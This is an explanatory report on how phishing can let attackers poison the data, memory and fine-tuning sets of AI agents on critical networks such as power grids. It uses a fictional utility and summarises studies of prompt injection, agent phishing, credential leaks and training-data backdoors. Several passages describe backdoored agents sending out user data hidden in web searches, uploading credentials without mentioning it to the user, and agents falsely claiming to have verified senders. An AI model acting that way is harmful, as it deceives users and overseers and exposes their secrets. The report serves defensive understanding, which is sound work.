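# Poisoning an AI agent's data after a phishing intrusion, and the danger of compromised agents in critical networks

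## What an AI agent is, what data it depends on, and where critical networks use it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read data, use tools and act over many steps without a person directing each one. Organisations connect agents to their documents, records and internal systems, so someone who can change those records can change what the agent does. An attack can start with phishing, a deceptive message that gets its recipient to give up credentials, grant access or run something harmful. If the message works, the attacker gains a foothold in the network, such as one employee's account. The attacker may then move to other machines and accounts (lateral movement) until they reach data that the agent learns from or consults. After they alter that data, the agent works from it with its own permissions, which may go well beyond those of the employee who opened the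 message.

A misled travel-booking agent wastes money, but a misled agent on a critical network is a greater worry, because people there act on its output and their actions affect physical equipment. A critical network is one that an essential service such as power, water, telecommunications or defence depends on.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a program whose developers have set billions of numerical weights by training it on text. It takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file or send a message on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies instructions, memory, tools, credentials and approval rules. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that a security analysis has to consider the model and harness together. A malicious rule inside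 a model may never do anything if the model has no authority, but even a sound model can cause substantial harm if its harness has too many permissions and somebody misleads it.

In a fictional example, an electricity distributor, which carries power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses, runs an agent in its maintenance office. The agent reads fault reports, maintenance notes and alarms, and drafts work orders for repair crews. It can open tickets in the maintenance system and query the control-room database, but it cannot operate switches. One morning several customers on a rural line report flickering lights, and a dispatcher asks the agent for a work order.

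1. The harness assembles the model's first input: the company's standing instructions, the dispatcher's request, the fault reports, and a description of each tool. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a search, a database query or a form that opens a ticket.
2. The model's output calls for the transformer's maintenance history. The harness searches the retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents. In a common design, software has already turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists, and the search returns the passages closest to the query. The harness pastes them into the model's next input.
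3. The next output calls for recent alarms. The harness sends a query to the control-room database using the agent's credentials, the keys or tokens that identify the agent to other systems and fix what it may do there. This account can read and cannot write.
4. The harness adds a record from agent memory, which holds notes the agent keeps from earlier work and reads again in later sessions. According to this one, a crew in March found that an alarm on the same line goes off in wet weather when nothing is wrong.
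5. The model drafts a work order and gives it low priority. The approval rules let the agent open the ticket by itself, but a dispatcher must release it before a crew goes out.
6. The harness saves a short record of the case to memory.

By the fifth step, the model's input is text that includes company policy, public complaints, notes that any maintenance employee could have edited, and a record the agent wrote months ago. The dispatcher sees the finished draft and probably never opens the note from March.

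Everything the agent read that morning was operational data, which consists of the documents, memory, instructions, measurements and logs an agent reads while working. Developers use training data to set or adjust the model's weights. It includes recorded user feedback and fine-tuning examples, a smaller set that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The distributor keeps its dispatchers' corrections to the agent's drafts as training data and fine-tunes the model on them twice a year.

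### Data poisoning, prompt injection and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering the data a system learns from or consults so that it behaves as an attacker wants. Some writers use the term only for training data. Matsuoka also applies it to memory and retrieval stores, and this broader sense is more useful for agents. The altered data need not contain a command. A maintenance note that falsely lists a transformer as newly replaced is enough to make an agent lower the priority of repairing it, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not detect the note.

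In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a case in which instructions inside a phishing email get an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

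A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes behaviour only when a certain condition, the trigger, is met. Matsuoka writes it as a policy with two branches, which in a shortened notation look like this:

$$p(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's output or action, and $s$ is the situation in which it acts, which has four parts: the current input, the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the memory or configuration, and the state of the harness. $T$ is the trigger, a test that returns 1 or 0. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to look normal, and accidental triggering to be rare. Since $T$ can depend on any of the four parts, a trigger may be a date, the presence of a particular tool, or an ordinary combination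 of subjects in an email. Testing the model in a chat window therefore cannot establish how the same model will behave inside a harness.

The three terms overlap. Poisoning is what the attacker does to the data, prompt injection is one kind of content the attacker may insert, and a backdoor is a pattern of behaviour that may result. A single altered maintenance note could involve all three if it carries an instruction that applies only to a certain substation. It is often more practical for a defender to ask where the malicious rule is stored, because the location determines how long it lasts. The table lists the possible locations, following Matsuoka's account.

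| Where the rule sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Altered training data or an altered model file | Until someone replaces the model or trains the rule out; it can survive some later fine-tuning |
| Agent memory or retrieval store | A false or added record | Until someone finds and removes the record; a replacement model will read it too |
| Harness | An altered setting, plugin or tool description | Until someone restores the harness; replacing the model does not help |
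| Current input only | A message or web page with injected instructions | While the text stays in the input, unless the agent copies it into memory |

Matsuoka found experiments that demonstrate each of these mechanisms separately. In evidence up to 5 August 2026, he found no publicly documented case of the full sequence he analyses, in which a dormant rule spreads across many agents and a trigger then sets off coordinated destruction.

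A compromised agent is one whose decisions an attacker has altered. Stealing an agent's credentials does not by itself compromise the agent in this sense. A thief with the distributor's database key can query the database only until the company cancels the key. But if an attacker has altered the maintenance notes, replacing the key does not correct the agent's decisions, because the agent will keep reading the altered notes.

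Part of the problem is known in the security literature by an older term, the confused deputy, which means a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because the logs record these actions as a trusted agent's normal work.

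Researchers who test such attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended result occurs. They define that result separately for each study, so the same percentage in two papers can describe different events.

### IT, OT and the boundary between them

A utility's information technology (IT) handles email, documents, billing and planning. Its operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that monitor and drive physical equipment. The US standards institute NIST defines OT as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies adopt this definition in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

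Engineers often divide IT and operational technology (OT) into levels using the Purdue model. Level 0 contains sensors and motors, and level 1 contains the local controllers that regulate them. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens that operators use to monitor and control a process. Level 3 holds site-wide systems, including the historian, a database that stores measurements over time. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to CISA and its partners, most AI at the operational levels consists of predictive models, such as software that flags an overheating bearing. They say language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data that the company has exported from OT.

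Companies guard the boundary between level 3, on the operational technology (OT) side, and level 4, on the business side, because an intruder who crosses into OT can affect machinery. The agencies prefer designs in which the OT side sends data out and no business system keeps a persistent connection into it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

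The invented distributor follows this advice only in part. Its agent sits on the business network and cannot operate a switch, but it queries the control-room database directly, through the kind of standing connection the agencies discourage. The read-only account prevents the agent from writing to the database, but it does not prevent a dispatcher from releasing a low-priority work order for a transformer that is about to fail. The error then reaches physical equipment through a person, without any computer on the OT side receiving a bad command.

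### What agents do in critical networks

The clearest account of agents in live use comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability for much of the western United States. Plant and line owners must send CAISO a request before they take equipment out of service, and it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a group of agents that CAISO now runs in production to help review these requests. One agent writes a nightly report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures and past outages with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Each night the system processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions.

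Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built the system. He is reporting on a 2026 conference panel that OATI convened, where a CAISO adviser presented the work. He gives figures for speed but none for how often the flags are right or how many problems the agents miss. CAISO's own publications cover an earlier stage. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, presents the tool as a prototype whose suggestions "will remain advisory", and CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still calls it a pilot. The claim that the system is now in production therefore comes only from the vendor, though OATI names its customer and gives specific numbers.

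The CAISO design is much like the fictional distributor's. Its agents retrieve historical requests and operating procedures from a data store, and a person approves the result. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation, which helps them catch anything the model has made up. This is less effective against poisoning, because a reviewer who checks a citation to an altered procedure will find the altered text. The number of agents may also grow. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes a plan for a library of hundreds.

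Evidence from distribution companies is thinner. DISTRIBUTECH's *The Digital Workforce for Grid Reliability* (2026), a conference announcement, describes the utility TECO using agents to analyse its distribution outage database and to automate some of its work on the North American grid's cyber security standards. Because the announcement mixes present achievements with promotion, it is not firm evidence that these agents are in live operation.

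Several other systems are research projects or tools on trial:

- The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, has put a tool called aLLarMa online for testing. As EPRI (2026) describes it, control-room staff ask plain-English questions about alarms and network data and get back summaries and priorities. That is close to one of the invented agent's jobs.
- eGridGPT, in NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), combines language models with simulations of the grid to assist control-room operators. Its developers have in mind floods of 1,000 alarms an hour.
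- Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have built GridMind, an agent that works with operators through conversation and runs several kinds of grid analysis.
- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is evaluating tools with Amazon Web Services in the laboratory's own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

None of these four is an agent with authority over a live grid. Much of the industry is still early in its use of any AI. The trade magazine POWER cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewables, in which 96% called AI a strategic focus and 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it.

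Public sources on AI agents in the water sector cover questions and products more than working agents. The software company Teneo.ai has begun marketing customer-service agents to electricity, gas and water providers, according to destinationCRM's *Teneo.ai Launches AI Agents for Utilities*. The agents handle outage calls, billing and technician appointments. The launch shows that Teneo.ai expects demand, but not whether any water company has bought the product.

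ASD's ACSC and its partners write in their guidance that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and addressed it to defence organisations, among others. The agencies are well placed to know, but they name no deployment, so their statement does not show whether defence agents sort paperwork or take part in operations. Their general reference to critical infrastructure also covers telecommunications, again without naming a deployment.

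Regulators also have trouble seeing how widely utilities use AI. New York's Public Service Commission voted in September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the spreading uses. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and its consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), the attorney general's office knows that the utilities use AI, but the extent is not public. Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026) notes that the request covers electric, gas and water systems.

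*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but if it is right, most utilities also lack provenance for their agents' data, a verifiable record of where each piece came from and who changed it. Without that record, if the transformer on the rural line failed, the fictional distributor's engineers could read the work order but could not tell whether the note from March was a crew's honest mistake or an intruder's edit.

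## How phishing gives an attacker access to an agent's data

An intruder who wants to edit a maintenance note needs a way to write to the place where the company keeps it, and phishing can provide one in two ways. The attacker can deceive an employee, take over their account and use it to change data the agent trusts. Or the attacker can send the deceptive message to the agent, which reads it in the course of its work. This second method doesn't require an employee to make a mistake or the attacker to take over an account. Security teams have long dealt with phishing aimed at people, including one attack that led to a blackout. The evidence on phishing aimed at agents is newer and comes almost entirely from tests.

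### From an employee's account to the agent's data

A phished employee usually gives up either a password, along with any one-time code, or an access token. A token is a string that an application presents in place of a password. If an employee approves a request from a malicious app, the sign-in service issues that app a token. The token may let the app read and edit the employee's files until someone revokes it, which changing the password may not do.

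Either way, the intruder starts with only the employee's permissions. The table shows a common arrangement for the data an agent depends on, though organisations differ.

| Data store | Who can normally write to it | What an ordinary phished account would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | Most people in the department | Often nothing; edit rights where the company restricts a folder |
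| Tickets | Nearly all employees, and sometimes customers through a form | Nothing to open a ticket or comment on one; a supervisor's role to close or delete other people's |
| Agent memory | The harness, which saves records of the agent's work | Permission to use the agent, if its users share one memory; an administrator's account to edit records directly |
| Agent instructions | The few people who run the harness | An administrator's or developer's account, or edit rights to the file that holds the instructions |
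| Fine-tuning sets | The team that trains the model, and indirectly any user whose corrections the company collects | Access to the training files, or an account whose corrections go into them |
| Measurement records | Sensors and control software; a few engineers can correct entries | An engineering account and usually a way across the boundary into operational technology (OT) |

Access is loosest at the top of the table, for sensible reasons. Companies restrict who can read sensitive systems because if a stranger reads customer records or network diagrams, the harm is immediate, nobody can undo it, and the law may require the company to report it. A wrong line in a wiki looks minor by comparison, since the next reader can correct it and the software keeps the old version. A wiki that only three people may edit also soon goes out of date.

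That works fairly well when the readers are colleagues, who may remember that nobody replaced the transformer last month or can call the author to check. An agent retrieves the same passage and uses it alongside data from closely guarded systems. Anyone who can edit a wiki page can now influence the agent's decisions, even though nobody at the company chose to give them that power.

The intruder may not need to edit anything, because they can often send the agent requests from an employee's account and so use the agent as a confused deputy. In another hypothetical example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent installs software patches, and a malicious insider asks it to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes them. An outsider with that insider's password could make the same request.

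### What one planner's account can change

Suppose an attacker phones a maintenance planner at the fictional electricity distributor, poses as the IT help desk and talks her into approving a login. With her account, the intruder can:

- edit the maintenance notes for any transformer, as every maintenance employee can;
- rewrite the shared repair procedures that planners look after;
- open tickets and comment on existing ones;
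- put requests to the agent in her name, and so influence the case records that the harness saves to memory;
- write to the dispatchers from her real mailbox.

The intruder cannot:

- change the agent's standing instructions or its approval rules;
- alter alarms or measurements in the control-room database;
- add examples to the fine-tuning set, which takes only dispatchers' corrections;
- release a work order to a crew;
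- operate a switch.

The planner's account is almost useless to an intruder who wants to open a circuit breaker right away, but more useful to one who can wait. The agent reads the planner's notes together with alarm data that she has no permission to see, and it drafts work orders that a dispatcher will probably release. The intruder can also ask the agent ordinary questions to learn which notes it retrieves for which equipment, and therefore which notes to change.

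An intruder can get past some of the limits with one more deception. A message from the planner's own mailbox is more convincing than one from a stranger, and if a dispatcher falls for it, the intruder can release work orders and put false corrections into the next round of fine-tuning.

### The 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity distributors

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. ICS-CERT, the US government team that then handled incidents in industrial control systems, published an account in February 2016 based on interviews with company staff. It reported that several people outside the companies had opened circuit breakers through the companies' own remote-access tools and control software. They struck the three companies within 30 minutes of one another.

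The companies believed the attackers had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. All three also reported infections with BlackEnergy, malware that reportedly arrived in phishing emails with Microsoft Office attachments. ICS-CERT suspected the attackers had used BlackEnergy to collect the credentials but had not confirmed this at the time. Ukraine's deputy energy minister said the attackers had begun gathering information at least six months before the blackout.

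The attack involved no AI and, in these accounts, no poisoned data, but it shows how much work it can take to get from a phishing email to a control room. The intruders had to find credentials that worked on the control systems, learn how each company operated its network, and then act on all three companies at once. Someone who poisons the fictional distributor's maintenance notes can skip most of that work, because the agent already combines office documents with control-room data. However, the effect is weaker and less certain, since a badly prioritised repair may cause an outage weeks later or not at all.

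### How many intrusions begin with phishing

Phishing is common, but recent reports do not rank it as the most common way for attackers to get in. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) is based on investigations of targeted attacks during 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It attributes 32% of intrusions to exploits, which take advantage of flaws in software. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, accounted for 11%, and email phishing for 6%, down from 14% in 2024. Together, the two made up 17% of intrusions. These percentages cover only investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

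The figures are different for cloud services. SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's cloud cases, voice phishing accounted for 23% and email phishing for 15%, a total of 38%, against 6% for exploits. The cloud figure is probably the more relevant one for poisoning an agent's documents, since many organisations keep their shared files and tickets in cloud services.

Verizon's annual report covers a wider pool of cases. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), they come from police forces, incident-response firms and other contributors, and the 2026 edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that software flaws were the entry point in 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, puts credential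 abuse at 13%. That figure does not measure phishing, because although some of those passwords will have come from phishing, others come from malware that collects saved logins or from criminals who sell them.

Mandiant's percentages may also undercount phishing. In 30% of its ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often by a different group, and that group may have used phishing. None of these reports includes a count of how often intruders went on to alter an AI agent's data. Mandiant did see credential-stealing malware called QUIETVAULT check infected machines for AI command-line tools and use them to search for configuration files, but its purpose was theft rather than altering records.

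Poisoning also takes time, because the intruder has to find out what the agent reads. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage, and spies are the intruders most likely to have the patience to poison an agent's data.

### Phishing the agent itself

An agent that sorts an inbox, answers tickets or browses the web routinely reads messages from strangers. Some of those messages contain prompt injection, while others are ordinary deception, such as a request for a file from someone posing as a colleague. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, calls the second kind agent phishing and argues that it needs a different defence. There is no hidden instruction to filter out, so the harness has to verify who is asking before the agent does anything sensitive. Varonis concedes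 that the two kinds overlap, because any request is in a sense an instruction.

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributes an agent's weakness to structural flaws rather than to greed or fear, which an agent doesn't have. In the experiments, one such flaw is that the agent treats the attacker's message as part of its task and carries on without checking where the message came from.

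*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test, now mostly of historical interest, of Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The researchers gave the agent credit card details, then let it come across a Reddit post that directed it to a fake shop. It gave away the card details in all 10 trials. When the researchers gave it the shop's address directly, the attack failed in all 10 trials. The agent apparently trusted the shop more when a well-known site had sent it there. The Reddit posts contained explicit instructions to the agent, so the attack combined phishing with prompt injection.

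Varonis tested newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in an agent that managed a mailbox of invented business records. It ran each scenario with two sets of instructions, the stricter of which required the agent to verify identities. In one scenario, an email from an outside address claimed to come from the team lead and asked for system credentials during an emergency. The agent found and sent the credentials, even under the strict instructions. It also sent an outsider a list of 247 customers after a casual request. However, it recognised a malicious app asking for access to a Google account and stopped before granting consent. Varonis sells products for this problem and gives no trial counts, so its results show that such failures happen but not how often.

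Whether an agent passes a phishing test depends heavily on which emails the testers use. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, first gave six agents phishing emails from public collections, many of them old, and the agents caught every one. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and revise its approach based on each agent's responses. Detection dropped sharply for four of the six, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up well. The researchers also wrote one general set of instructions for writing phishing emails and tested the resulting emails on nine other agents. Four of these caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

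The emails that worked tended to look like the continuation of a job already under way. When Tan and colleagues replaced that framing with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every message. In Varonis' test, an urgent message from a supposed boss succeeded, but the set-ups differed. Varonis' agent had a mailbox to search and a problem it could solve, whereas Tan and colleagues' agents read a single email, chose an action from a list and sometimes drafted a reply. The compliance rate in that study counts unsafe choices and unsafe drafts, and no agent sent anything. The batches of emails were also small, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between old emails and new ones.

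In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured what agents submitted to fake login pages. They gave seven models invented account details in a sealed test environment and counted a leak whenever any of those details reached a page that had no right to them. When the user supplied a link and told the agent to sign in, the models leaked details in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing runs, depending on the model. More worrying for a company, agents also leaked details when they had only been asked to sort an inbox. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each leaked in 1.8% of those runs, GPT-5.6-luna in 20.3% and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in 40.1%.

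Low rates can be misleading. Opus 4.8 also submitted nothing in 88.3% of the legitimate cases, so much of its safety came from not acting. The high rates partly reflect an attack that is harder to carry out than registering a misspelt address. One of the eight warning signs was a page at the correct address but without encryption, which an attacker could exploit only by intercepting the connection. When told to sign in, Opus 4.8 submitted details to 90.6% of such pages, and they account for roughly a third of its leaks in that setting.

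Agents do better when they are given the means to check. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the official addresses and told the agent to compare them, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. Without such help, agents seldom check. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 played a fraudster who messaged an agent many times, posing as a relative, a colleague or an official. The fraudster could send messages but had no access to the agent's instructions or tools. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away credentials.

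In the Chinese-language tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B. In English, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. In the workplace tasks, which are closest to a company's situation, the rate was 31.7% in Chinese and 65.0% in English. Every model verified less than a third of the claims it could have checked. The attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent had no way of checking, for instance because it could not reach the person the fraudster was impersonating.

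He and colleagues also counted how often agents claimed to have done something they had not, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 195 times in the Chinese tasks. A defender investigating a suspicious message should therefore look for a record of the check itself rather than rely on the agent's statement that it verified the sender.

These experiments measured payments, clicks and leaked secrets, not whether a deceived agent would write a false entry into a company's records, so their percentages cannot be used as the odds of data poisoning. They do show how phishing an agent can give an attacker access to a person's account. In some of He and colleagues' runs, the agent followed a link to a fake page, fetched the user's real password from the password manager and typed it in. The attacker then has an employee's login and can edit everything that account can edit, although the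 employee never saw the message.

The fictional distributor's agent reads fault reports from the public but has no password manager. Anyone who reports a fault, such as flickering lights, can put text in front of the agent, and when the case closes, the harness saves a record of it to memory.

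## Corrupting the data an agent is trained on

The fictional distributor fine-tunes its agent twice a year on the corrections that dispatchers make to its drafts. An intruder who has taken over a dispatcher's account can add their own corrections, which the next training run incorporates into the model's weights. Even if the company then cancels the dispatcher's password and restores every maintenance note, the agent will still behave as the intruder trained it to.

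### How altered examples teach a hidden rule

An agent's training data consists of examples that each pair a situation with the output the model should produce. For each example, training software calculates the probability the model assigns to that output, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to increase it. The procedure doesn't check whether the examples are genuine.

Suppose a training set holds $B$ clean examples and $N$ poisoned ones. Training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

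$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) \; - \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a'_j \mid s'_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with those weights produces output $a$ in situation $s$. Each clean example pairs an ordinary situation $s_i$ with the right output $a_i$. Each poisoned example pairs a situation $s'_j$ that contains the trigger with the output $a'_j$ that the attacker wants. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, so the sum shrinks as the model gets better at reproducing both kinds of example.

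If the two kinds call for different outputs, the model can't reproduce both by behaving the same way everywhere. It can do so by telling the situations apart, and the trigger is what differs between them. The result is the two-branch policy that Matsuoka describes, which fits on one line once the weights are included:

$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = T(s)\, p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\, p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s)$$

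The agent follows the malicious branch, $p_{\text{mal}}$, when the trigger is present ($T(s) = 1$) and the benign branch, $p_{\text{benign}}$, when it is absent ($T(s) = 0$). A rule learned from training data is stored in $\theta$ and copied with the model file, whereas a poisoned document or memory record can produce the same two branches without changing $\theta$.

At the distributor, an intruder might submit corrections that lower the priority of transformer repairs at only one substation. Honest corrections from the other dispatchers keep the model accurate for the rest. An engineer who tests the new model on a sample of old fault reports will probably see good work orders, since few of the reports will concern the targeted substation.

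### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

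Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on roughly 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was:

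$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%.

The share matters little, probably because clean documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't contradict the rule. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, and suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

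Making a model produce gibberish would be a poor way to attack a utility, because anyone reading the output would notice at once. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They also taught a model to switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiment, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. No model in these experiments used a tool, and the researchers left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data.

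### Backdoors that act through tools

In *BadAgent*, an early experiment on agents that is now of historical interest, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to run commands on a computer, navigate websites and shop online. With at most 500 backdoor examples, the agents carried out the attacker's action in at least 85% of trials with the trigger and in none without it.

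The small number of poisoned examples is less alarming because the training sets were also small. According to the paper, half of the training data was poisoned, but its table of results by proportion lists the same figures for 100%, so the true share is unclear. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the result depended on the fine-tuning method. On the command-line task, the attack success rate fell to 35% with one method and stayed at 100% with the other.

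Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built a backdoor called Back-Reveal that steals what an agent has stored about its user. The trigger is a combination of ordinary words from the user's field, such as medicine or education. When a question contains that combination, the agent answers it but also looks up the user's details in its memory, encodes them and sends them to the attacker's server inside what looks like a web search.

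The backdoor worked in more than 94% of triggered trials for every combination of model and field. With triggers of two or three words, it activated by mistake on at most about 0.3% of ordinary queries, and the models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. The researchers used 2,500 training examples for each trigger and ran everything in a sealed environment with invented users.

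*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poisoned training data it takes to backdoor agents that do software work by issuing commands. Once the date in their instructions reached a chosen year, the backdoored agents issued the right command and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at standard settings their replies to the user never mentioned the upload.

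The agent learned to leave the upload out of its replies, although the researchers hadn't specifically trained it to conceal anything. A user who relies on the agent's summary would therefore miss the theft. The researchers made each poisoned example by copying a clean conversation, changing the date and inserting the extra command, but they kept the original reply, which didn't mention the command. When they showed the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

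Across 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, Pallakonda and colleagues found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data. From about 1,000 examples, success was common. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training loss was almost identical, so engineers watching it during a run would have had no warning.

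Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models performed the malicious action on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The others had learned the malicious action but often performed it without the trigger, which makes a backdoor easy to find.

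| Experiment | Poisoned examples | What the model learned | Who the attacker is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 250 worked, 100 failed | To produce gibberish | Someone who can alter part of the data |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 500 | To run a harmful command, click a planted button or buy a planted product | The model's publisher |
| Zhang and Pei | 2,500 per trigger | To send out stored user details | The model's publisher |
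| Pallakonda and colleagues | None worked below 750; success common from about 1,000 | To upload credentials and not mention it | The model's publisher |

In all three agent experiments, the attacker trains the model and offers it for download, and so controls every training example, the training settings and which run to release. An intruder with a phished account has much less control, so these success rates are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for the distributor.

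### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to make it helpful and safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training also erases backdoors. They built models that behaved helpfully until a cue appeared in the context, then behaved harmfully. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one such cue as the current year in the model's instructions.

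The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, so it hid the behaviour more effectively and looked safe in tests. Souly and colleagues add that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, and that the researchers had not inserted them during pretraining.

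Later results vary with the backdoor and the method. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned agents on clean examples and still saw attack success rates of 90% or more.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports better results from a more deliberate procedure. The defender fine-tunes a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger into the agent, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the harmless one away. Across 115 experiments, the initial fine-tuning erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the removal step eliminated almost all the rest. In agents with up to four backdoors, the initial fine-tuning erased only about 36%, but removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others.

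The researchers could check whether each backdoor was gone because they had planted it themselves. A company that suspects poisoning doesn't know the trigger, so it could run the same procedure but would have no direct way to confirm that it worked.

### What an intruder can reach

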